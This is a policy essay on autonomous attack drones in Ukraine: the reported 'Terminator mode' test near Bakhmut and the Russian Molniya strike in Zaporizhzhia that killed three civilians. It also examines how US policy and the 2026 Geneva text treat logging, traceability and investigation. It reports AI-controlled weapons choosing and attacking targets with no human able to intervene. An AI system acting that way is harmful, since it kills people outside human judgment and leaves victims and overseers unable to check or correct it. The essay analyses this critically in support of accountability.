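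The method would still carry risk. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and a kilometre in 36. If the pilot locks on from a kilometre away and the link then fails, a family could walk into the blast area before the drone arrives, and nobody could call it off. The method also needs a working link when the pilot selects the target, which the pilot may not have in a heavily jammed area or far behind the front.

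An army can also keep the pilot by having the drone trail a thin optical fibre. Both armies fly many of these drones. Radio jamming does not affect the fibre, and the pilot has a clear picture until impact, so the unit also gets a better recording. But the spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosives or a larger battery, and the fibre can snag or break. An army that uses fibre gives up range and payload for oversight, even if its main aim is to hit more targets.

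### The test near Bakhmut

The first public claim that Ukraine had used drones to kill soldiers without human oversight comes from one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who has a commercial interest in such drones. craigssmith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* describes him as a professional gamer and wealthy games entrepreneur who now has a drone start-up. Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy that Ukraine had sent ten autonomous quadcopters to the front in 2024. The test reportedly took place near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and the story became public in June 2026.

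In this account, operators launched the drones towards the battlefield and switched them to a "Terminator mode", in which the software searched a defined area and attacked what it found. From then on, Kokhanovskyy said, there was "no connection to the drone at all" and no video (Tom's Hardware, *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*, 2026). The army later sent piloted drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

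Even if this is accurate, the pictures taken afterwards don't show most of what happened in the attack. Ten drones had hit three known targets. Several may have dived on the same truck, and others may have missed, run out of power or struck something that the piloted drones did not find. Nobody watching afterwards could tell whether the soldiers were fighting, lying wounded or trying to surrender when the drones reached them. The law protects wounded soldiers who have stopped fighting as well as those who surrender.

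Kokhanovskyy also said that the drones would kill everything they saw. This may be a salesman's exaggeration. If it is true, the software did not distinguish soldiers from civilians, and the legality of the attack depended almost entirely on what the commander knew about the area before launch. Near the front line outside Bakhmut, the commander may have had good reason to believe that no civilians remained. The intelligence behind that belief would be more useful to an investigator than anything the drones could have recorded, except perhaps about whether anyone tried to surrender.

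Ukraine has not confirmed the test. Mako, writing in Small Wars Journal, thinks it is unlikely to do so, because official Ukrainian policy prohibits using AI in the final stage of an attack. But officials at the press event indicated that the government was discussing with defence companies whether to relax the rules. In July 2026 Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, said that Ukraine was testing AI systems that select targets independently in Russian-occupied Crimea. Nobody has reported any deaths from those tests.

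Because the test was a one-off, one academic whom New Scientist consulted inferred that it must have shown that keeping a human in the loop works better. That is possible, but the policy against autonomous attacks would also explain why Ukraine did not repeat the test.

It may not have been the first attack of its kind either. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that weapons needing no data link, such as the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, had attacked retreating fighters in Libya. The panel did not establish whether those weapons had killed anyone.

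### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is much better, mainly because the drones came down in a city that Ukraine controls. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap drone shaped like a small aeroplane, exploded near a petrol station. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. In August The New York Times published an investigation based on the findings of Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage.

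The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) gives a reconstruction of the attack. Operators sent the drone towards a particular petrol station. On the last stretch, its software was supposed to pick a target on its own, and its developers had reportedly trained it to recognize propane tanks. But the drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded before reaching a tank.

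The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator. Inside them, investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots that costs a few hundred dollars. Its data was unencrypted, so the experts could view stored images of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera's view to stay on course. They could also read code that they said showed which kinds of objects the software had been trained to recognize and attack.

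People in Zaporizhzhia probably had less warning than they would have had of a piloted drone. Three days earlier, 24 Канал's *Россияне начали массово применять в Запорожье автономные дроны "Молния" с ИИ* (2026) had reported, citing the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, that Russia had begun using autonomous Molniyas there in large numbers and that drone detectors did not work on them. Detectors that rely on a drone's radio signals cannot detect a drone that isn't transmitting.

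### Did the drone choose its target?

News reports generally call the drone fully autonomous, but accounts differ on how much the operators decided. According to The Insider, the operators chose the station and the software chose the object to hit. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. If so, a person had chosen both the place and the type of object, and the software only had to find a tank.

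The drone would meet the Geneva draft's description of an autonomous weapon in either case, because the description covers weapons whose users set the target parameters in advance. But software that picks one of several tanks at a station somebody has already chosen decides much less than software that searches a city for tanks.

It is also uncertain whether the software selected anything on this flight. Cruise missiles have used stored pictures of the ground to navigate since the 1980s, so the terrain images alone do not show that a drone can select targets. The code does suggest that this drone could, but it exploded before it reached a tank. It may have recognized one and flown towards it with the building in the way, or it may have been following its programmed route and flown too low.

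It is also unclear whether the readable data came from the drone that killed the three civilians. New York Times reporters photographed the computers from two other drones, which had failed to explode, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians does not appear in the article. Meduza's summary attributes the data to the drone that struck the city, whereas The Insider's refers to modules from other Russian drones. The drones came in the same attack and were probably much alike, but an investigator should not assume that all six carried the same software and settings.

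Nvidia identified the computers from the reporters' photographs, but the account of the code comes from Ukrainian experts and has no outside confirmation. Ukraine has an obvious interest in publicizing Russian attacks on civilians. The findings do fit what analysts have seen in another Russian drone, the V2U. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the V2U also has no parts for operator control but carries enough computing power to run AI. Observers have seen it select targets independently.

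### What an intact log would add

The wreckage is good evidence of what the drones could do, but much weaker evidence of what a particular drone did in its last few seconds.

| Question | Evidence from the wreckage and the site | What a log of the flight could add |
|---|---|---|
| Could an operator intervene? | No antenna, and no radio signals from the group | Little |
| What was the drone built to attack? | Code showing the types of target | Which of those types the operators had switched on |
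| Where was it going? | Stored images of the terrain | The programmed destination and the path it flew |
| Had it selected a target? | Unknown | Each object it detected, its score, and when it began its dive |
| Why did it explode where it did? | The position of the building and the debris | Whether it tried to turn, lost its way or had a mechanical fault |
| Were people visible? | Witnesses and the place where the victims died | The last images from the camera |

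A drone does not need a radio link to keep such a log. The computer on these drones already stored terrain images and software, and it could also have stored a few hundred camera frames. An explosion would often destroy the frames, but some of the drones in this attack came down largely intact. If all six had kept logs, investigators would at least have learned how the intact ones behaved, and those had probably run similar software to the others over the same streets.

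Anyone who finds such a log can read it only if it is unencrypted. The Ukrainian investigators learned as much as they did because the Russian developers had left the terrain images and target code unencrypted. An army that follows good security practice would encrypt this data and so remove a source of evidence, unless it also agreed to let an outside body decrypt the records after an incident.

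### Can anyone verify an attack out of contact?

León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher in international law in The Hague, argues that when jamming has cut off drones behind enemy lines from their pilots, it becomes "impossible to verify what the drones saw or targeted", even after the strike.

The claim is too strong. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's own article cites forensic findings from Zaporizhzhia, which include the drone's intended target and the fact that no operator was in contact with it. The claim about what drones saw is better supported. Nobody has published images from the fatal drone's camera, and without them it is impossible to know whether the three victims were in view. The images are missing because no recording from the drone survived, or at least investigators have not described one. A drone can still keep a log even when jamming prevents it from sending one.

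How well each side can investigate a strike depends largely on who controls the place where the drone lands. In Zaporizhzhia the victims' side had the wreckage, the site and the witnesses, so it could investigate better than the attackers. Russia may never learn from its own data why the drone missed the station. Near Bakhmut, any remains of the Ukrainian quadcopters lay among Russian positions, and Ukraine had only aerial pictures taken after the attack.

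So Castellanos-Jankiewicz's argument applies best to an army that wants to check its own attacks. A commander who launches a hundred drones without links will not know which hit a tank, which hit an ambulance and which crashed in a field. Piloted drones can inspect the area later, as they did near Bakhmut, but they need a working link and some of the pilots that the other drones freed up. Where a radio link is impossible, the commander may have to rely on satellite images or reports from the enemy's side.

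The side that holds the wreckage is rarely neutral either. Matthew Rosenquist argues in *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (Help Net Security, 2026) that international agreements should include the authority to investigate incidents. In Zaporizhzhia, outside investigators could have copied the data from the intact computers and confirmed the Ukrainian reading of the code. They would still have needed Russia's cooperation to find out who programmed the flight and what that person knew.

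### Who is responsible when nobody is watching?

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". International criminal law usually requires intent tied to a specific attack. A commander is therefore unlikely to face prosecution if a drone that is out of contact kills in a way the commander could not foresee.

On the opposing view, which Castellanos-Jankiewicz's article links to a paper by the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, the people who launch a weapon remain responsible for what follows, including the precautions they should have taken. Losing contact does not end that responsibility, because they knew before launch that they would have no contact, just as an artillery crew knows it cannot call back a shell.

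Schmitt's view fits Zaporizhzhia better. A person sent the drone to a petrol station in a city. If the station was purely civilian, attacking it was unlawful whichever tank the software selected. If it was supplying Ukrainian forces, the planners still had to weigh the military gain against the foreseeable risk to customers and passers-by. Those judgments came before launch and did not involve the software. To assess them, investigators would need the Russian mission file, orders and intelligence, which would be just as hard to get if a pilot had flown the drone.

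International criminal law is also less uniform than Castellanos-Jankiewicz's short article suggests. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Stanislav Galić over attacks on civilians in Sarajevo, and held that recklessness could be enough for that crime. The International Criminal Court generally requires more than recklessness. A state can owe reparations for what its armed forces do even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

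Castellanos-Jankiewicz has a stronger case when the intended target is lawful but the software makes a mistake. Suppose a commander sends a reasonably tested drone to destroy rocket launchers in farmland, and it hits a type of drilling truck that nobody had thought to include in the tests. The commander is responsible for the launch, as Schmitt holds, but may have done nothing wrong. Courts would probably treat the deaths as a tragic accident.

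They should be less forgiving the tenth time it happens, because by then the commander ought to have foreseen it. But if the drones have no link and keep no recoverable log, the army may never learn about the first nine, especially if they happened on the enemy's side of the front. Its commanders could then truthfully continue to say they knew of no such problem. To hold them responsible, a court would have to find that launching the drones with no way to learn about their mistakes was itself reckless, or a failure to take feasible precautions.

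That is a reasonable standard to apply to an army that could have recorded more. It could fit recorders to drones used in training and fly some of them, without explosives, over areas with civilian traffic. It could recover and examine unexploded drones from its own side of the front. It could use piloted drones to film a sample of the areas it attacks, before and after the attacks. These measures would use up some drones and take pilots' time, but the rest of the force could still fly without a link.

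## What US policy and the 2026 Geneva text require

Armies could record far more of what their weapons do, but the rules rarely require them to. The main US policy on autonomous weapons does not expressly require a log of each attack. In Geneva, states were still arguing over the word "traceable" the day before they adopted a text on these weapons in September 2026. Both documents deal mostly with work done before an attack, such as tests, training and legal reviews.

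### Human judgment and testing in Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate depends on the weapon and the mission. A commander who decides where, when and against what type of target to release a munition may satisfy this requirement without approving the strike itself. The directive does not ban weapons that fire without a person's approval, though people often describe it that way.

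The directive's requirements for testing are stricter. A weapon has to work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and interferes. It has to finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from the operator. If it starts to operate differently, for instance because its software keeps learning, the Pentagon must test it again.

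The directive requires controls that are easy for a trained operator to understand, show the system's state, and make clear how to switch functions on and off. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown is right, a clear display of the operating mode might have saved the pilot. But the directive sets no minimum time for the operator to react, so a clear warning that appears eleven seconds before impact could comply.

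Senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before the forces receive them. Some weapons under human supervision are exempt, including those that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, so a system used like Patriot in automatic mode would generally not need this approval. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

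These steps produce many documents about a type of weapon, but the directive does not require the weapon to record each engagement. Other Pentagon rules require units to report suspected violations of the law of war, but a unit can do that from witness statements alone, as units with rifles do.

### What the Pentagon means by "traceable"

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles under which its use of AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under the traceable principle, relevant personnel must have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation. This includes "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources", design procedures and documentation. The 2023 directive applies the principles to weapons that use AI and adds that relevant personnel should be able to explain the technology.

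This is mainly about tracing how engineers built a system, and it does not clearly cover reconstructing a particular output. An army could document the origin of every training image and still have no copy of the image that triggered an attack.

The governable principle gives a better argument for logging. It requires systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can switch off if they behave in unintended ways. An army probably could not notice such behaviour across thousands of munitions without keeping data from their flights. But this is an inference from a broad principle, and a commander who keeps no logs could argue that an operator watching a live screen is enough to meet it.

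"Relevant personnel" also limits who can audit a weapon. An engineer from another Pentagon office is independent of the operator and could check the weapon's documentation, but the principle gives a foreign investigator or a victim's family no right to see it.

The January 2023 directive was probably still in force in late 2026, and the principles with it, at least for weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for faster adoption and for contracts allowing any lawful use, but OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon a month later still cited the directive. Sari (2026), a legal working paper on how autonomous weapons select targets, also relies on the 2023 version.

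Neither is a statute, and the Pentagon can rewrite both. Congress has required it to report changes to the directive within 30 days, but that requirement does not let lawmakers veto them.

### How the Geneva wording changed

Unlike US policy, the Geneva text needed the agreement of every participating state. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 called for realistic simulations, training, "understandable human-machine interfaces" and internal investigations. It did not mention logs or use the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" or "explainable".

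The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated the first draft of a final report on 7 July 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. The four terms were now in paragraph 39(c), according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC wanted to keep them because they help put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. The chair's team then revised the provision twice in early September, when it was briefly paragraph 40(c).

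| Draft | Wording on understanding the weapon |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Testing, training and understandable interfaces, with none of the four terms |
| July 2026 | Functions "adequately" predictable and reliable, with traceability and explainability |
| Debated on 2 September | All four terms, without "adequately" |
| Debated on 3 September | "Adequately" back before "reliable", "predictable" and "traceable" kept, "explainable" gone |

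The provision always used "should", which made it a recommendation. Its supporters still defended it because a future treaty might start from this wording.

### The argument over "traceable"

The best record of the debate is the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial automatic transcript. It has obvious mistakes, such as "laws" for LAWS, but the positions are clear enough.

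On 2 September Mexico welcomed predictability, explainability and traceability as foundations for meaningful human control. Peru said the final text should mention traceability and explainability because they were key to compliance with IHL, and Spain took much the same view. Ukraine, which probably has more experience of these weapons than any other country present except Russia, defended predictability and reliability as "ordinary common sense", since any responsible user of a weapon would want them. It did not mention traceability or explainability in its statement on this provision.

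Australia wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" before the terms. In its view, a system has to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment and keep the weapon's effects within the law. Singapore, also worried about how high the standard would be, supported bringing back "adequately" or "sufficiently", as did Japan. A qualifier seems reasonable because nobody can predict a weapon perfectly, but it would leave each state to decide for itself what is adequate.

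The British delegate said that none of the terms had a distinct legal meaning and that people might misunderstand "traceable". Traceability is generally about reconstructing a system's life cycle, the origins of its data and the logic behind its outputs, "not about tracing a weapon system back to an accountable decision maker". Since this is close to explainability, Britain preferred to mention only explainability.

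Britain was right about the meaning, but "traceability" would have been the more useful word to keep. Engineers with the munition's images and software can reproduce the score of 0.91 exactly, whereas explanations of image-recognition models are often unreliable. An army could meet a strict traceability rule by fitting a recorder and keeping its software versions, but it might never meet a strict explainability rule for a weapon that finds its targets with a neural network.

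By the next day the chair's team had instead removed "explainable". Several delegations, including Chile, Pakistan, Austria and Peru, regretted the removal, according to the United Nations transcript for 3 September. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots said explainability had always been one of the measures needed to ensure that people understand these systems.

The United States then said it would prefer to delete the whole provision. It had a "more fundamental concern" about some of the terms and thought they would need much more work if they stayed. It was comfortable with most of the other measures in that part of the text, but wanted the text to link them to the purpose of complying with IHL. Israel backed deletion and particularly objected to "traceable", because it was unclear what standard the word set or how it related to IHL.

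The objection is awkward for the United States, which has applied a principle called "traceable" to its own AI since 2020. The two positions are partly compatible, because the Pentagon decides what its own principle means and can change it, while other governments and perhaps courts would interpret the same word in an international text. Even so, the United States could have offered its own definition after using the term for six years.

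A delegate from Nottingham University proposed defining traceability as recording, retaining and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour, which would have come close to requiring a log. Pakistan said it did not see how there could be accountability without traceability. It accepted that absolute predictability was impossible and was open to qualifying the word "predictable", as Turkey wanted. Switzerland asked how anyone could comply with IHL, for instance in assessing collateral damage, without being able to anticipate a weapon's effects.

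The Russian delegate did not comment on the four terms in that session and asked only for a shorter sentence on testing. This silence is not evidence that Russia supported the terms, since it wanted to weaken or delete several other provisions. The United States also refused to accept one of those provisions, which called for reviewing weapons again after they are modified.

### Logs and investigations

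The only explicit proposal for logs came from academics. On 2 September a delegate speaking for Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security argued that the four terms would be more useful as specific requirements than as a list of labels. The text already covered three of them in substance elsewhere. For example, the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate is in effect a rule about predictability. The text covered traceability least.

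Utrecht therefore suggested adding a sentence to the paragraph on investigations, saying that states should "retain records such as operational logs" sufficient to review how a weapon had functioned. This was probably the most practical idea in the debate, because it would have tied record-keeping to investigations, where the records are needed, and did not require agreement on what "traceable" means.

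The version of the paragraph debated on 3 September dropped the words about investigation, reporting and appropriate action. The British delegate noticed that the sentence now seemed to lack an object. It called for internal mechanisms without making clear what they should do about incidents.

States also disagreed about how strong the duty should be. The United States wanted to replace "must" with "need to", because it did not think international law already imposed this obligation, and Britain and South Korea agreed. Russia wanted states to be merely "encouraged". Panama wanted to keep "must". Ukraine had argued the day before that the duty to have effective ways of investigating was already part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

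This argument matters more for logging than the one about the word "traceable", because an army that has to investigate incidents has a reason to preserve the evidence, whatever term the text uses.

Sri Lanka raised a similar worry about human control after the chair's team added the words "as feasible" to the paragraph on human judgment. It feared that in intense fighting an army could call supervision unfeasible and let its weapons run unmonitored. The concern is fair, because a salvo of missiles would quickly overwhelm a Patriot crew that tried to approve every shot. But a rule without that qualifier would be hard to apply to Patriot.

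### The report adopted on 4 September

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Its definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system covers weapons and other technology "operating together" if they can, without needing an operator to intervene, find, choose and attack a target "in a way that results in loss of life".

Before the adoption, In den Bosch put on record that the group understood this to depend on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, a system still counts if people set only a category of targets, such as rocket launchers, and the system decides which objects belong to it. The drone in Zaporizhzhia would therefore count under the final wording too.

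Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that components "operating together" could cover a much looser network, in which one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and a third machine fires. The combination might change from one attack to the next. If that reading is right, investigators might need records from every machine that contributed, because a recorder on the weapon alone would miss much of the decision.

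The fate of the traceability provision is less clear. It was still unresolved when the open debate ended on 3 September, and the negotiators finished the text in informal meetings. The following week, In den Bosch presented the result to a preparatory committee, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The presentation mentioned a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "can be understood", but did not mention traceability, explainability or logs.

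If the adopted report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) kept the word "traceable", it is probably in paragraph 38, because the paragraph before it had moved from 38 to 37. Including the word would not establish a duty to keep engagement logs, since the drafts that contained it left its meaning open.

Austria told the same committee that the result was well below its expectations, and that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. The deletions included a paragraph instructing states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply with IHL. Austria still considered the report a solid basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reached a similar conclusion.

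Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations. It also stated for the record that nothing in the report required states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. That was Turkey's own reading, but the opposite would be hard to argue from a text that leaves open the legal form of any future instrument.

### Should the rules be binding?

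The report went to the convention's Review Conference in November 2026, where supporters of a treaty failed to get a mandate to start negotiating one. States agreed to keep working on an instrument by consensus and left its legal force undecided. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and the Singaporean broadcaster CNA attribute this to opposition from the United States and Russia.

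Most states that had taken a position on the text were ready to go further. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number was over 70, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, a monitoring group linked to Stop Killer Robots. But decisions require consensus, so the supporters could not outvote the two opponents.

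Supporters argue that technology is moving faster than diplomacy. Austria said that without common rules, each country would develop its own approach and its own interpretation of the law. It added that another mandate only for discussion would not resolve the questions left after ten years of talks. The ICRC and the UN secretary-general urged states in August to set limits before the weapons spread beyond control.

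The ICRC also thinks restating IHL is not enough. It supports a binding treaty with two rules that the July draft left out. One would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also worries that police forces and criminals would eventually use them.

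The other rule would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus may be a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying schoolchildren by the time the weapon finds it. Because a tank does not change in this way, the rule would make the user's forecast much simpler, although it would not help if the software mistook a bus for a tank.

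Russia argues that IHL already applies in full to these weapons and that there are no convincing arguments for additional bans or restrictions. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its form. It also says that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Turkey opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument and wants to protect legitimate research and industry. The United States has long preferred voluntary commitments, such as the political declaration on military AI that it launched in 2023. Under that declaration, states should make their methods, data sources and documentation auditable by their own defence personnel, which is similar to the Pentagon's principle.

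The claim that existing law is enough is fairly strong for attacks on obviously civilian targets, which are unlawful whatever fires the weapon. It is much weaker for record-keeping, because international humanitarian law has no general rule that an army must document why it attacked something. An army can therefore obey every targeting rule and still leave outsiders unable to verify that it did.

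Protocol V of the same convention, adopted in 2003, is a precedent for a rule on records. It requires states to record the explosive weapons they use, as far as practicable, so that people can clear unexploded ones afterwards. The United States has joined it. These records cover the type, quantity and location of munitions, not the reasons for an attack, and states may take their security interests into account when sharing them.

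A binding rule would also be hard to enforce. As Gubrud and Altmann point out about inspections, an army could change a weapon's software as soon as the inspectors had left. That is an argument for requiring records in a treaty from the start, and perhaps also why some governments would refuse to sign it.

If the convention stays deadlocked, supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and got strong treaties that the United States, Russia and China never joined. Russia says taking the subject to another forum would be counterproductive. A treaty without those three would not cover many of the most advanced autonomous weapons, although it could still influence what their allies buy.

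### The invented attack under both sets of rules

Suppose the battalion that hit the drilling truck was American, and the United States followed the Geneva text as if it were binding. The munition searches an area of farmland for rocket launchers, so the exception for defending bases and ships does not apply. Senior officials would have approved the munition twice, unless the deputy secretary had waived the review.

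| Record | US directive and AI principles | Geneva text |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Required before the munition enters service | States should test |
| Legal review | Required | Required only as far as a state's existing obligations go |
| Origin of the training pictures | Required in some form by the "traceable" principle | Arguably, if "traceable" survived |
| The change of threshold from 0.95 to 0.85 | Not expressly, unless it made new tests necessary | Not expressly |
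| Images, scores and times from the flight | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| A report on the two deaths | Under separate rules, if the unit suspects a violation | Through internal mechanisms, at least in the December draft |

Both sets of rules best cover the records that exist before launch, which would show whether the Army had ever tested the munition on drilling trucks and what it had told the commander about the risk. Records from the morning of the attack have the weakest protection. The munition in the example radioed its log back, but the Army chose to include that feature, and a cheaper model without it could pass the same review.

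The directive leaves unclear whether lowering the threshold requires new tests. It requires them if the system operates differently, and a lower threshold makes the system attack more things. But the Army could reply that 0.85 was within the range it had already tested. An investigator could check this against the test report, but could find out which officer changed the setting, and why, only if someone had kept a record.

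The eleven-second warning would probably pass as well, because the message was clear and the operator had an abort key. Under the directive, an investigator could ask whether the controls suited the danger of a mistaken attack. The commander could answer that the human judgment lay in the limits on area, time and target type, and that the operator was only an additional safeguard.

An investigation might never begin. The December draft's duty to investigate covered incidents that may involve violations of IHL, but the battalion's log records a hit on a launcher. The battalion has no sign of an incident until somebody visits the wreck or the drillers' families complain. A rule requiring the Army to check a sample of its attacks would catch some of these cases, but neither document contains one.

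If the deaths came to light, the battalion's superiors, military prosecutors, the Pentagon's inspector general and the officials who approved the weapon could all demand the records. Congressional committees could ask for them too, and could threaten the programme's budget if the Pentagon refused. A law from December 2024 requires the Pentagon to report to Congress, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Congress would learn from those reports that the munition was in use, but not necessarily what it had hit.

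The families would have much less information. They could file a request under the US Freedom of Information Act, as anyone can, but the act exempts properly classified documents. The Pentagon would probably withhold the images, the recognition model, the threshold and the rules of engagement, all of which might help an enemy avoid the munition. It might release the time and place of the attack and a summary of its findings. The New York Times had to sue to get the video of the Kabul strike, even though the Pentagon had already admitted its mistake.

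The Geneva text would not help outsiders investigate an attack. The mechanisms it calls for are internal, so the state that carried out the attack would investigate itself. The text creates no inspectorate and no procedure for a victim or another government to request a log. In the December draft, even sharing experience of legal reviews was voluntary and subject to national security and commercial secrecy. A company that had trained the recognition software could therefore also keep its training data from foreign investigators.

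Utrecht's sentence on operational logs would have closed part of this gap. It would have required the Army to keep the images, the scores and probably the change of threshold, so the Army's own prosecutors could not have found that the records had never existed. The Army would still not have had to show the records to anyone else.
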